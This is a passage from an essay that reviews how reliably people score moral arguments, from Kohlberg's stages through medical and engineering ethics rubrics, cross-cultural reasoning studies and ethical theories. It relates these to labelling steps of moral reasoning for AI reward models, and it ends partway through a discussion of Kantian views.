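Psychologists were scoring people's moral arguments decades before language models wrote any, and hospitals and universities have since developed their own schemes. Trained scorers often agree well. But under most of these schemes they rate how mature or thorough an argument is, which they can do without deciding whether it is right.

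### Matching reasons to a manual

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg believed that the reasons people give for moral decisions develop through a fixed series of stages. In his Moral Judgment Interview, the interviewer presents a dilemma, asks what the character should do, and keeps asking why. In the best-known dilemma, Heinz's wife is dying, and the only druggist who can supply the drug she needs charges more than Heinz can pay. The interviewer asks whether Heinz should steal the drug.

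People at stage 1 appeal to punishment and obedience, and people at stage 2 appeal to their own needs and exchanges of favours. Stage 3 reasoning is about pleasing others, and stage 4 reasoning is about law and social order. People at stage 5 appeal to rights and to rules that a society could agree to change. The theory also has a stage 6, for universal principles, but scorers generally count it with stage 5.

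Colby and Kohlberg's scoring manual, *The Measurement of Moral Judgment* (1987), has 17 steps. *Measuring Moral Judgment* (Elm and Weber, 1994) describes them in three groups. The scorer divides the interview into judgments, matches them to standard judgments in the manual, and converts the matches into a stage score. The manual lists 219 standard judgments for the Heinz dilemma and a second dilemma, about a father who wants his son's savings.

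The matching is much like step labelling, since the scorer takes one reason and decides which label fits. But the label gives the stage of the reason, regardless of which side the reason supports. One person can defend stealing the drug and another can oppose it with reasons at the same stage.

Scorers agree closely. Elm and Weber call the method "well within the limits of acceptable reliability". In *Layers of Structure*, Theo Dawson found correlations mostly between 0.85 and 0.97 among eight expert scorers, and describes this range as similar to the figures in earlier work, including Colby and Kohlberg's. But correlation doesn't measure whether scorers give the same score. Two scorers can have a correlation of 1 even if one always places people a full stage higher than the other does.

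Dawson's scorers read up to 42 passages, each a complete argument for a claim, and explained their thinking as they went. The two who had studied with Kohlberg always gave scores within one stage of each other, and within half a stage 88.2% of the time. The other six used a system that measures how abstract and how logically organised an argument is, whatever its topic. When Dawson compared scorers from the two groups, their scores were within one stage 97.6% of the time and within half a stage 71.4% of the time.

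Scores on Kohlberg's scale run from 1 to 5 in half stages. Two people choosing among these nine values at random would land within one stage of each other 48% of the time and within half a stage 31% of the time, so the experts did far better than chance. Dawson had picked passages that covered a wide range of complexity, which made agreement easier. Raters can tell a child's argument from an adult's more easily than they can rank six fluent steps by the same language model.

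The scorers often gave the same score for different reasons. In one passage, a person says that life would be richer with an education because "your mind would be open to a lot more things". All eight scorers put this at the equivalent of stage 3. One considered what the speaker meant by a richer life and an open mind. Another noticed that the speaker saw education as adding to a life but not transforming it. Others ignored the meaning and pointed to the form of the argument, which links two abstract ideas in a simple chain. Raters who give a step of moral reasoning the same label could also have different reasons, for example if one checks the inference and another checks the premises.

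Dawson thinks the scorers agreed because they were all responding, knowingly or not, to the complexity of the argument. An analysis of 378 interviews with people aged 5 to 86 supports this, with a correlation of 0.92 between Kohlberg's scores and the complexity scores after correction for measurement error. If Dawson is right, the high reliability of moral stage scores mostly shows that people can agree on how sophisticated an argument is. Someone can defend a terrible act in a sophisticated way, so a process reward model trained on such scores might score elaborate reasoning above sound reasoning.

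### What the manual settles in advance

Kohlberg and his colleagues started from a theoretical sequence of stages drawn from moral philosophy and Jean Piaget's work on children. They then interviewed a group of New England schoolboys every four years. The team discussed each interview at length, gave it an overall stage using an earlier version of the scheme, and took the manual's examples from the boys' answers. According to Dawson, earlier versions gave results that didn't fit how people developed, and the team revised the criteria.

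A scorer who uses the manual therefore inherits a ranking of reasons. The psychologist Carol Gilligan objected to that ranking. As *The Moral Justification Scale* summarises her view, Kohlberg's theory treats abstract principles as the highest form of moral judgment and penalises people who focus on what a decision does to relationships. (Other critics have questioned whether the stages hold across cultures.)

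In the diagnosis case, someone might argue that telling the patient would break her trust in her family just when she needs them most. A scorer might well match this argument to stage 3 and an appeal to the patient's rights to stage 5, and a second trained scorer would probably do the same. Someone who shares Gilligan's view could agree that both matches follow the manual and still think the argument about trust is the better one.

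Elm and Weber report that several studies support using Kohlberg's theory for both sexes. These studies are relevant to the charge that the scheme is biased against women, but they don't settle whether principles should rank above relationships, because men and women could get the same average score on a scale that ranks reasons in the wrong order.

Another critic, Cortese, complained in 1984 that the scoring was poorly standardised and that the researchers doing it were biased. Elm and Weber think the later manual largely fixed this, because it distinguishes the stages more clearly and gives many more examples. More examples can reduce scorer error, but they don't resolve Gilligan's complaint about which kinds of reasoning are classed as advanced.

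Kohlberg's choice of schoolboys also affected his scoring manual. Dawson describes a study of 637 interviews in which Kohlberg's scores and the complexity scores were within half a level of each other 84% to 89% of the time for more advanced reasoning, but only 50% to 61% of the time for simpler reasoning. Dawson thinks this is because Kohlberg's youngest boys were already 10, so the manual's examples of early reasoning came from children who were too advanced. A manual for labelling a model's steps could fail in a similar way on kinds of argument its writers had never seen.

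### A test without a scorer

James Rest, a psychologist who had worked closely with Kohlberg's group, avoided the scorer altogether. In his Defining Issues Test, people read six dilemmas, each with a set of ready-made statements about what matters. They rate how important each statement is and then rank the top four. The main result is the P score:

P = ranking points given to stage 5 and 6 statements / all ranking points available

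If first place earns 4 points, second 3, third 2 and fourth 1, a person who puts such statements first and third on a dilemma gets 6 of the 10 points, or 60%. Nobody has to interpret the answers, so the reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.80 that Elm and Weber report describe how consistent people's answers are, not how well scorers agree.

The test's designers now decide in advance which stage each statement represents. The statements are condensed from what people said in Kohlberg's interviews (Thoma, 2023). For instance, concern about the law belongs to stage 4 if the reason is that society needs order, but to stage 2 if the reason is jail. The experts who wrote the rubrics for *MoReBench* made a similar decision when they chose their criteria.

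People tend to score as more advanced reasoners on Rest's test than in Kohlberg's interview, probably because recognising a good reason is easier than producing one. Raters who mark a model's steps are also recognising reasons, and they may approve of a well-phrased reason that they would never have thought of.

Second, Rest included some statements that sound lofty but mean nothing. Researchers discard the results of people who rank too many of these highly. A team collecting step labels could add a few such steps and screen raters the same way. This would catch raters who reward the tone of an argument, without requiring the team to take a side on any moral question.

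### Ethics consultants reading hospital records

Most hospitals in the United States offer ethics consultation, in which someone with training in ethics advises on a difficult case. Pearlman, Foglia and colleagues, in *Ethics Consultation Quality Assessment Tool*, introduced a way to judge these consultations from their written records. The rater considers how the consultant stated the ethical question, what information they gathered, how they analysed the problem and what they recommended, then rates the consultation at one of four levels, from poor to strong.

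In *Training to Increase Rater Reliability When Assessing the Quality of Ethics Consultation*, Pearlman, Alfandre and colleagues (2018) tested whether a short course could teach 28 ethics consultants to use the tool. In each of six online sessions, the consultants rated and discussed one or two records with the teachers. Their scores moved closer to scores that experts had set beforehand, but only a minority reached the target of matching the experts at least 80% of the time.

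These raters did this kind of work professionally. Most of them would have failed a screen that required 80% agreement with an expert key, a slightly stricter rule than the one for PRM800K. Pearlman and colleagues suggest more sessions or a different protocol, which should reduce slips. But the course, like the 80% rule, counted every mismatch as an error, even if a consultant had a good reason for it.

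The consultants were generally more accurate when the question was only whether a record was acceptable (the top two levels) or unacceptable (the bottom two). Part of this improvement is automatic, because anyone who picks the right level also gets the category right, and someone who picks 4 instead of 3 still gets the category right. The consultants also did better on records at the two extremes, which suggests that the hard part was telling middling records apart.

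A single level for a whole record doesn't show where a rater and the experts disagreed. Two people could both judge a consultation weak for different reasons, one because they found the analysis poor and the other because they thought the consultant should have spoken to the patient's daughter.

### Engineering students' case analyses

The Pittsburgh-Mines rubric is for essays in which engineering students analyse an ethical dilemma. It gives separate scores for recognising the dilemma, using information, analysing the case, taking different perspectives and resolving the problem. In the version that Shuman, Besterfield-Sacre and colleagues (2003) set out, each score has five levels. The levels for recognition run from not seeing a problem to clearly framing the key dilemmas.

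Nine people from engineering, philosophy and bioethics developed the scoring rubric by scoring essays, discussing their differences and scoring again. Shuman, Sindelar and colleagues (2004) report in *Can Our Students Recognize and Resolve Ethical Dilemmas?* that two raters then used it to score 158 analyses from a course at the University of Pittsburgh. The analyses covered four cases, including one about an early artificial heart transplant and one about a medical product recall. The paper doesn't give the two raters' professions.

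Agreement, measured by Cronbach's alpha, ranged from 0.74 for the artificial heart to 0.90 for the recall. Unlike Krippendorff's alpha, this measure is unaffected if one rater is stricter than the other by a constant amount. It also measures the reliability of the raters' combined score. If the two raters' scores were equally spread out, these alphas correspond to correlations between the individual raters of about 0.59 and 0.82.

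Shuman and colleagues also tested whether the raters' scores differed significantly on each of the five components in each case. They found no significant difference in 16 of 20 comparisons. They don't say which components the other four involved, although three were in the cases students analysed at the start of the course. But the test compares only the overall level of two sets of scores. If one rater gave half the essays a 5 and the rest a 1, and the other did the reverse, the test would find no difference.

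The rubric also reflects some moral positions. An essay gets the lowest level for resolution if it resolves the case by citing a rule, and the highest if it finds a creative middle way that satisfies everyone involved. In the diagnosis case, asking the patient what she wants to know would probably score well, because it leaves room for the family's concern. Answering that the doctor must simply tell her, because competent patients have a right to the truth, would score worse. Many ethicists would defend that answer, and some would say that looking for a compromise gives the family a say it shouldn't have.

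Shuman and colleagues later scored analyses by 120 students, 17 of whom had taken an ethics course. Having taken one barely correlated with the overall score (0.079). On one of the three cases, about cutting down old trees to prevent road accidents, those 17 students averaged 0.42 points higher than the others. Shuman and colleagues conclude that a general ethics course doesn't seem to help with engineering dilemmas. But the rubric may also fail to reward some of what philosophy courses teach, and 17 students are too few to tell. A single trained grader scored all the analyses "for consistency", so the study doesn't show whether another grader would have agreed.

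### Judging one reason at a time

In medical education, *Can Students' Reasons for Choosing Set Answers to Ethical Vignettes Be Reliably Rated?* (Goldie, Schwartz and colleagues, 2004) came much closer to step labelling. Students read short cases, chose one of several set answers and wrote down why. Seven raters then judged how well each reason fitted a consensus that experts had already reached. They rated ten students on nine cases, on two occasions.

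Inter-rater reliability for the initial rating was only 0.39. This coefficient is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in the answers; the rest comes from the raters and other noise. So the raters often disagreed on whether a short written reason matched the expert consensus, even though they had that consensus to refer to.

Goldie and colleagues then analysed each student's total over the nine cases. The raters were the largest source of variation, and further analysis showed that they were inconsistent. Having people rate the same reasons twice helps to investigate such inconsistency. A rater who gives different verdicts on the two occasions can't be applying a settled moral standard, so at least one of the verdicts is probably an error. If two raters each repeat their own verdict and still disagree with each other, their disagreement is more likely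 to be principled.

By their estimate, four raters per student would give acceptable reliability. The standard formula for averaging shows why more raters help. For k raters, each with reliability r, the average has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.39, the average of two raters' scores would have a reliability of 0.56, and the average of four would have a reliability of 0.72. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent and cancel out, but differences in moral standards cancel only in a limited sense. If two of the four raters side with the patient and two with the family, their average may be stable, but it represents a position that none of them holds, and it would change if the team hired four different raters.

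### Raters from different professions

Poirier, Hecht and colleagues (2015), in *Health Professions Ethics Rubric*, had two pharmacy and two dental faculty members score the same ethics cases from 16 teams of students. A colleague who hadn't scored the cases then led a discussion to settle on a consensus score. The study calculated agreement with and without the consensus scores. Agreement without them is more informative, since people who have just negotiated a score together will tend to be close to it.

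The four raters form six pairs, one within pharmacy, one within dentistry and four mixed. Lower agreement in the mixed pairs than in the other two would suggest a difference between the professions. An overall coefficient can't show this, and with only two raters from each profession, the difference could easily be between individuals rather than professions.

Anyone recruiting raters would care more about whether ethicists rate differently from clinicians, or clinicians from lay people. The studies of consultation records and engineering essays didn't measure either difference. Pearlman and colleagues compared ethics consultants with an expert key, and Shuman and colleagues compared two raters without separating them by profession.

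Such a gap would also need careful interpretation. In the diagnosis case, an oncologist might mark step 2 unsound because most of her patients have guessed the truth and made plans anyway. An ethicist might accept step 2 and object that the rule in step 3 doesn't follow from respect for persons. The patient's daughter might object only to the weighing in step 5. Their labels would differ partly because the oncologist knows something the others don't, and that part of the disagreement could disappear if she told them.

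### What training can show

Training helps people apply a shared standard. The consultants moved closer to the expert scores, and the two raters in Dawson's study who had studied with Kohlberg agreed very closely. Those two had helped develop the scoring systems and relied on the principles behind them instead of the manual, so their agreement may be hard to reproduce with newly hired raters and a set of instructions.

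Agreement after training is not evidence that the standard is right. Suppose a hospital wrote a manual under which any step that ranks a patient's wishes above her family's is unsound. With enough practice, raters would agree on how to label the weighing in step 5. Raters trained on the opposite manual would agree with each other just as well, but they would give that step the opposite label.

Evidence for a scoring manual has to come from somewhere else. Kohlberg's theory predicts that people move through the stages in order without skipping any, which can be tested. Elm and Weber report that research has found this pattern, but the finding is weaker evidence if Kohlberg's team revised the scoring when earlier results didn't fit. Even a perfect sequence would show only that people use some reasons later in life than others, not that the later reasons are better.

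Elm and Weber also describe research that links moral behaviour to moral reasoning, among other influences. This link could support the manual only if researchers had an independent way to decide which behaviour was right.

### From whole texts to single steps

| Instrument | What gets a label | What the label means | Use for single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Judgment Interview | Single reasons, then the whole interview | Stage of development | The matching procedure transfers, but the stages don't measure soundness |
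| Defining Issues Test | Ready-made statements | Importance to the person taking the test | The meaningless statements transfer as a check on raters |
| Ethics Consultation Quality Assessment Tool | A whole record | Overall quality | Scores whole texts only |
| Pittsburgh-Mines rubric | Five features of a whole essay | Level of skill | Suggests separate questions for different kinds of step |
| Goldie and colleagues' method | One written reason | Fit with an expert consensus | Closest to a step label |

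Reliability is probably lower for single steps than for whole texts, because an interview or essay score combines many small judgments and some of the errors cancel out. On the artificial heart case, the estimated correlation between two raters was 0.59 for the average of five components. If those components all measured the same thing and the raters' errors were independent across components, the correlation for one component would be only about 0.22. The true figure is probably higher, because a rater who is harsh on one part of an essay tends to be harsh on the rest.

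The two methods that judge single reasons compare each reason with a manual or a consensus. Neither specifically tests whether a reason follows from the one before it, which is part of what makes a step sound. Step 4 of the diagnosis case is that the family's request does not express the patient's own wish. A scorer would have trouble assigning this to a stage of moral development, and it might not be on an expert's list of good reasons. But the argument needs it, because without it the rule in step 3 can't be applied to this patient.

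## Cross-cultural studies of how people judge reasons

No published study appears to have given the same steps of moral reasoning to raters from several cultures and compared their labels. Recent studies of language models come close, but their raters are also language models. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) had 13 models judge moral cases in English and Chinese, then used five models to identify the moral values in the answers. The five were within one point of each other about 95% of the time, but this is weak evidence about people, since models trained on similar text may agree where people from different cultures would not. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) also used a language model to label ethical theories and phases of reasoning. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) compared the moral views of 20 models with surveys of people in many countries, but those people gave opinions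 on topics such as political violence and did not judge arguments.

The evidence about human raters is indirect, because none of the people studied labeled a moral argument step by step. Psychologists have asked people in different countries which of two arguments they prefer, whether a conclusion follows, and which moral reasons count. Medical researchers have surveyed members of different ethnic groups about cases much like the diagnosis case.

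### Choosing between two arguments

The best-known claim in this field comes from *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction* (Peng and Nisbett, 1999), which argued that Americans tend to decide which of two opposing claims is right, while Chinese people tend to look for some truth in both. Peng and Nisbett call the second approach dialectical.

In the experiment closest to step labelling, 32 Chinese and 34 white American graduate students in the natural sciences at the University of Michigan compared arguments for the same conclusion. One pair of arguments was against Aristotle's belief that heavier objects fall faster. The logical argument, which was Galileo's, was that this belief leads to a contradiction. A heavy object on top of a light one should fall faster than the heavy one alone, because the two weigh more together, but also slower, because the light one acts as a brake.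 The dialectical argument was that Aristotle must be wrong because he considered objects in isolation from wind, weather and height. Another pair was for the existence of God, with one argument based on the need for a first cause and the other on the need for a viewpoint above all individual ones.

For each pair, students said which argument was more persuasive and which they liked more, so they could choose the dialectical one up to four times. The Chinese students chose it 2.22 times on average and the Americans 1.56 times. The difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, which is usually considered moderate. A randomly picked Chinese student would score higher than a randomly picked American about two times in three.

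Peng and Nisbett conclude that the Chinese students preferred the dialectical arguments. But 2.22 out of 4 is nearly an even split, and with 32 students the difference from an even split isn't statistically significant. The Americans clearly preferred the logical arguments, but it is safer to conclude that the Chinese students had little or no preference.

One strength of the design is that both arguments in a pair reach the same conclusion, so a student's belief in God can't by itself explain the choice between them. However, picking a favourite is different from labelling, since a student could prefer one argument for God and think both unsound. Mercier (2011), in *On the Universality of Argumentative Reasoning*, objects that two topics are far too few to support a general claim about how cultures reason.

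The same students also wrote about two everyday conflicts, and the difference between the groups was larger. Peng and Nisbett counted an answer as dialectical if the student considered both sides and looked for a compromise. On a clash of values between mothers and daughters, 72% of the Chinese answers and 26% of the American ones were dialectical. On a conflict between school and having fun, about half of the Chinese answers were, compared with 12% of the American ones. The Chinese students would have scored higher under a rubric like the one for engineering students, where the top level goes to a middle way that satisfies everyone. They might also have disliked step 5 of the diagnosis case, where one duty outweighs the other concern.

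Mercier suggests instead that the Chinese students may have cared more about the mother's point of view and about schoolwork. If so, they differed over what matters in these conflicts, not over how to handle contradiction. Among raters of moral steps, a general taste for compromise would affect nearly every weighing step, while a concern for parents would affect only cases that involve parents.

Later attempts to repeat the findings have had mixed results. *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?* (2015) tested alternative interpretations of two of the original experiments, added a new experiment, and found that Chinese and French participants behaved similarly overall. In *Dealing with contradiction in a communicative context*, Van der Henst and colleagues found that Japanese and French participants both gave more weight to their own belief when someone else contradicted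 it. Mercier adds that another of Peng and Nisbett's results, a Chinese preference for proverbs that contain a contradiction, has been hard to replicate.

On the other side, *Cultural Differences in Expectations of Change and Tolerance for Contradiction* (2010), a review of a decade of research, concludes that many studies have replicated the core finding, though it defines that finding broadly, as a difference in how far people see the world as contradictory and constantly changing. A recent meta-analysis led by Julie Spencer-Rodgers supports a version of this finding. It combined 139 studies with 23,629 participants in 28 countries, and South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, China and Hong Kong had the highest scores, according to *East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change* (Setionago, 2026).

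Those participants filled in a questionnaire about how contradictory, flexible and changeable they thought they were. Someone can describe herself as full of contradictions and still mark an argument down for containing one. The evidence that East Asians and Westerners describe themselves differently is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they judge arguments differently.

### Judging whether a conclusion follows

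A person who rejects an argument may object to a premise or to the inference, and researchers can easily confuse the two. Norenzayan, Nisbett and colleagues (2002), in *Cultural Preferences for Formal versus Intuitive Reasoning*, retell an interview from the 1970s with a Kpelle man in West Africa. The interviewer told him that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer, then asked whether Mr Smith was a Kpelle man. He replied that he didn't know Mr Smith and had never seen him.

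One participant might seem unable to draw the inference, but he never tried, because he wouldn't reason from claims about a stranger. Mercier reviews later work in which people without schooling solved such problems perfectly or almost perfectly once they accepted the terms of the task. A rater who refuses to assume a moral argument's premises could look just as illogical to someone who sees only the labels.

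In one experiment, Norenzayan and colleagues asked 93 Korean students in Seoul and, in Michigan, 92 European American and 74 Asian American students to rate from 0 to 10 how convincing they found arguments such as "All birds have ulnar arteries, therefore all penguins have ulnar arteries". Other arguments used a more typical bird, such as the eagle, instead of the penguin. The two versions are equally valid because eagles and penguins are both birds.

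Half the students in each group rated the typical versions first, and half rated the atypical ones first. On this first set, the Koreans found the typical versions far more convincing, by about 1.25 standard deviations (converted from the reported test statistic). The difference was about 0.45 for Asian Americans and 0.24 for European Americans, and the latter was not statistically significant. But on the second set, all three groups rated typical conclusions higher, and to the same extent. Seeing both kinds of argument was enough to remove the cultural difference. The order in which a team presents steps to raters could therefore create or hide such a difference.

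Another experiment is loosely related to step 4 in the diagnosis case, where the reasoner applies a rule. Students memorised a rule for sorting cartoon animals into two categories by their features, then sorted new animals. Some of the new animals belonged in one category under the rule but closely resembled an animal from the other. East Asian students made more errors on these animals, relative to their performance on the rest, than the two American groups did. Only about half of the 28 East Asian students received the rule, so the estimate is rough. If the tendency carries over to moral rules, it would matter most for cases that meet a rule's stated conditions but resemble a familiar exception.

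The most direct test of inference involved 99 Koreans and 87 European Americans. Norenzayan and colleagues told them to suppose that the premises were true and decide only whether the conclusion followed. Some conclusions were believable and some were not. People tend to accept an argument more readily when they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Unsworth and Medin (2005), in *Cultural Differences in Belief Bias Associated with Deductive Reasoning?*, later obtained the data and published the full percentages:

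| Argument | Koreans who called it valid | European Americans who called it valid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 86.9% | 92.0% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 62.9% | 76.7% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 17.9% | 27.0% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 9.5% | 16.1% |

For valid arguments, belief in the conclusion made a difference of 24 percentage points among the Koreans and 15 among the Americans. Norenzayan and colleagues took this as a sign that Koreans are less inclined to separate an argument's logic from its content. They found no such difference between the groups for invalid arguments.

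Unsworth and Medin noticed that the Koreans were less willing to call arguments valid, whatever the kind. When the researchers averaged each group's success at accepting valid arguments and rejecting invalid ones, the groups were about equally accurate, whether the conclusion was believable or not. They concluded that there was no evidence that the Koreans had a greater belief bias.

Equal accuracy doesn't quite establish that two groups have the same belief bias. A believable conclusion leads people to accept more arguments, both valid ones, which raises their accuracy, and invalid ones, which lowers it. These effects can cancel out.

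A comparison of odds tests the point more directly and supports Unsworth and Medin. The odds are the share of "valid" answers divided by the share of "not valid" answers. For valid arguments, a believable conclusion multiplied the odds of a "valid" answer by 3.9 among the Koreans and 3.5 among the Americans. For invalid arguments, it multiplied them by 2.1 among the Koreans and 1.9 among the Americans. The gap in percentage points looked larger for the Koreans mainly because the Americans were closer to 100% and had less room to rise.

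The remaining difference is that the Koreans were stricter. Half of these arguments were valid, and the Koreans called 44% of them valid while the Americans called 53% valid. Unsworth and Medin say the reason is unclear. A similar difference among raters of moral steps would lower their agreement even if they ranked the steps in the same order, because stricter raters would mark more borderline steps unsound. A team could check for this by comparing how often each rater uses each label.

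### Which moral reasons count

A sound step must also have acceptable premises, and studies of moral reasons suggest that cultures differ more on this half of the definition. In 1992, the psychologists Joan Miller and David Bersoff gave children and adults in India and the United States dilemmas that set justice against a duty to someone close. In one, a man can deliver the rings to his best friend's wedding only if he steals a train ticket. Indian participants put the duty to the friend first more often than American participants did.

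Both groups can follow the arguments that stealing wrongs the ticket's owner and that missing the wedding lets down a friend, and neither would find a mistake in the other's logic. They disagree over which consideration matters more, as raters may in step 5 of the diagnosis case.

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) studied disagreement over whether a reason counts at all. They told people in Brazil and the United States about acts that are offensive but harm nobody, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it. Well-off, educated participants were more likely to treat such acts as a matter of custom or personal choice, while poorer participants were more likely to call them morally wrong. Social class made a larger difference than nationality.

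A rater who thinks only harm matters would mark "this dishonours the dead" as irrelevant, while another might consider it the strongest point in the argument. The equivalent in the diagnosis case would be the step "telling the patient would disrespect her family". AMAeval's raters could mark a value as irrelevant to a case, and a label like this would record the disagreement better than "unsound".

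In 1985, John Snarey reviewed 45 studies that had used Kohlberg's interview method in 27 countries. The first four stages appeared widely, but the principled reasoning of stage 5 was rare everywhere and absent from the traditional village societies in the review. Snarey suspected that Kohlberg's scoring manual was part of the reason. It had few examples of principled reasoning based on community or collective good, so scorers could not recognise such reasoning and gave it a lower stage.

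A later review by Gibbs and colleagues (2007) covered 75 studies in 23 countries that used a written test instead of the interview. It also supported the view that the earlier kinds of moral reasoning occur across cultures. This is good evidence that people in many places recognise appeals to exchange, trust and social order as reasons, but it doesn't show that they would give those reasons the same weight.

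### Whether to tell a patient that she is dying

In *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995) interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. They asked about a case very close to the diagnosis case, in which a doctor finds that a patient's cancer has spread and believes it can't be cured. Respondents said whether the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer, whether the doctor should tell the patient that death is likely, and who should decide about life support later.

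| View | Korean American | Mexican American | African American | European American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor should tell the patient about the cancer | 47% | 65% | 88% | 87% |
| The doctor should tell the patient that he or she will probably die | 35% | 48% | 63% | 69% |
| The patient should make the decision about life support | 28% | 41% | 60% | 65% |

At least 90% of each group thought the doctor should tell the family. The groups also differed in education, income and religion, but ethnic group was the strongest predictor of people's answers when Blackhall and colleagues analysed these factors together.

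The second question applies to the diagnosis case, where the family wants to hide that the cancer is terminal. About two-thirds of the Korean Americans would have sided with the family. But they answered only a question about what to do, and different respondents could have answered "no" because they rejected different steps.

Some may have rejected the rule in step 3, that respect for persons requires telling competent patients unless they have said they don't want to know. Blackhall and colleagues describe a family-centred view in which hearing bad news and making hard decisions are the family's responsibility. Someone with this view can accept that doctors must respect the patient but think that respect means sparing her this burden. Others may have accepted the rule in most cases but thought, contrary to step 5, that protecting a dying person from distress matters more.

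Part of the disagreement could be factual. Blackhall and colleagues cite reports of Chinese and Ethiopian families who opposed telling the patient the truth because they expected the patient to lose hope, and studies in which Latinos were more likely than Anglos to believe that cancer is a death sentence. A rater with such beliefs expects the truth to do more harm, so she might reject step 5 even if she shares the values of a rater who accepts it. Evidence about how patients react could change her label.

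The answers about life support are relevant to step 4, the claim that the family's request does not express the patient's own wish. Most Korean American respondents (57%) wanted the family to make the life-support decision. A rater who shares this view may think the family is entitled to speak for the patient and see little point in distinguishing the family's request from the patient's wish.

These are all disagreements over premises, if premises include facts and the weight of values. A Korean American and a European American respondent could still agree that if doctors must tell every competent patient who has not refused, and this patient is competent and has not refused, then the doctor must tell her. A labelling form could separate these judgments by asking raters first whether a step follows, assuming the earlier steps are right, and then whether they accept it. Norenzayan and colleagues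 asked for the first judgment in their instructions for judging validity.

The yes-or-no questions may also overstate how much people would disagree about step 6, which advises the doctor to ask the patient what she wants to know. Blackhall and colleagues make nearly the same recommendation, that doctors ask patients whether they want to receive information and make decisions or would prefer their family to do so. Someone who answered "no" in the survey might well accept that advice, since it lets the patient hand the matter to her family. Raters could therefore agree on the conclusion but disagree on steps 3 and 5.

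Attitudes to disclosure can also change quickly. Blackhall and colleagues cite a 1961 survey in which 90% of American doctors did not tell patients they had cancer. When researchers repeated the survey in 1979, 97% had a policy of telling them. A panel of American doctors would probably have rejected step 3 in 1961 and accepted it in 1979. The Los Angeles interviews are three decades old and covered only older people, so their percentages don't show what any of the four groups would say today.

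### Nationality as a stand-in for culture

People in the same group often disagree too. Two European Americans chosen at random from the Los Angeles survey agree 57% of the time on whether to tell the patient that death is likely. Two Korean Americans agree 55% of the time, and one person from each group 44% of the time. Recruiting raters from only one of these groups would raise agreement somewhat, but two raters would still disagree more than 40% of the time. Across the whole survey, ethnic group accounts for about 7% of the variation in answers to this question and 14% for the question of whether to tell the patient about the cancer.

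Some differences within groups are large. Among Mexican Americans, 83% of those who used more English and spent more time with Anglos thought the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer, compared with 60% of the rest. Among Korean Americans, the figure was 25% for those aged 81 or over and 52% for younger respondents. Among European Americans, 81% of Protestants favoured telling the patient that death was likely, compared with 61% of the others.

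The group labels can also be misleading. Every Korean American in the survey scored low on the measure of English use and contact with other Americans, and chose to do the interview in Korean. They were older immigrants in one city, and may have little in common with a Korean American graduate student who labels reasoning steps for an AI company. In Norenzayan and colleagues' experiments, Asian Americans who had grown up in the United States either reasoned like European Americans or fell between European Americans and the East Asian students.

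Peng and Nisbett's sample had a similar limitation. In four of the five experiments, the Chinese participants were studying in Michigan and had lived in the United States for several years. Peng and Nisbett argue that this exposure probably made the differences smaller than they are between the two populations. That may be true, but students who choose to study abroad could also differ from their compatriots in ways unrelated to exposure. Mercier quotes Fu and colleagues (2007) as saying, about styles of handling conflict, that "high within-group variance often swamps between-group variance".

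Larger samples help only if they are also broader. Setionago notes that most participants in the 28-country meta-analysis were urban university students, that many countries contributed only one or a few studies, and that there was little data from Africa or South Asia. Online recruitment may reach more people. *Western researchers can and should be accessing Eastern samples* (2023), a poster on Chinese survey platforms, repeated an earlier comparison of how people group objects and ideas, with 3,535 participants. It also found that different translations of the same material produced noticeably different answers, though the researchers judged most of the differences acceptable. A team that translates moral arguments for raters in several countries would need to check whether disagreement over a step comes from the translation.

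Blackhall and colleagues warn doctors not to predict a patient's wishes from her ethnic group and advise them to ask her. Teams that collect step labels could likewise ask raters direct questions, such as whether a family may decide what a sick relative hears. A rater's answer would probably predict her label on step 3 better than her nationality would.

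## How philosophers of different ethical traditions judge the same step

A rater's view on whether a family may decide for a sick relative is often part of a wider theory of what makes actions right. Philosophers defend such theories in print, and we can use their writings to estimate, to some extent, how they would label a step. Nobody appears to have asked them to label the diagnosis case, so the verdicts below are inferences from the theories.

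Four raters are enough to show the range of views. An act utilitarian thinks the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone equally. A Kantian, following Immanuel Kant, thinks we must always treat people as ends in themselves, never merely as means. A virtue ethicist, usually drawing on Aristotle, considers what someone with virtues such as honesty and compassion would do. A Confucian role ethicist thinks that roles such as mother, daughter and doctor make people who they are, and that acting well means living up to those roles. The philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont developed this reading of Confucius, though other scholars read him as a virtue ethicist.

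| Rater | Step 3: respect requires telling competent patients | Step 4: the family's request is not her wish | Step 5: the duty to tell outweighs her distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarian | False as a strict rule | True, but barely relevant | Wrongly weighed |
| Kantian | Accepted, or too strong | Accepted | Right result, wrong comparison |
| Virtue ethicist | Incomplete | True, but incomplete | Incomplete |
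| Confucian role ethicist | False or incomplete | Irrelevant | Wrongly weighed |

### Deriving the rule

An act utilitarian rejects step 3 because no rule about telling patients holds when breaking it would do more good. In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill called truthfulness a sacred rule but allowed exceptions, such as keeping bad news from someone who is dangerously ill. A rule utilitarian, who judges acts by the rules that would have the best results if people generally followed them, might accept the rule in step 3. But she would still fault the derivation, because she would base the rule on its results rather than on respect.

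Kantians would probably accept the derivation, but they can disagree about how much it proves. Kant's essay on lying to a murderer at the door is about what people assert. A doctor who waits for the patient to ask has not asserted anything, so a Kantian could think that respect forbids lying to the patient but doesn't require the doctor to volunteer the news. Kantians can also dispute the exception for patients who don't want to know. The philosopher Rosamond Rhodes has argued on Kantian grounds that people have no right to remain ignorant of their genetic risks, because autonomy can't justify refusing the information one needs to direct one's own life.

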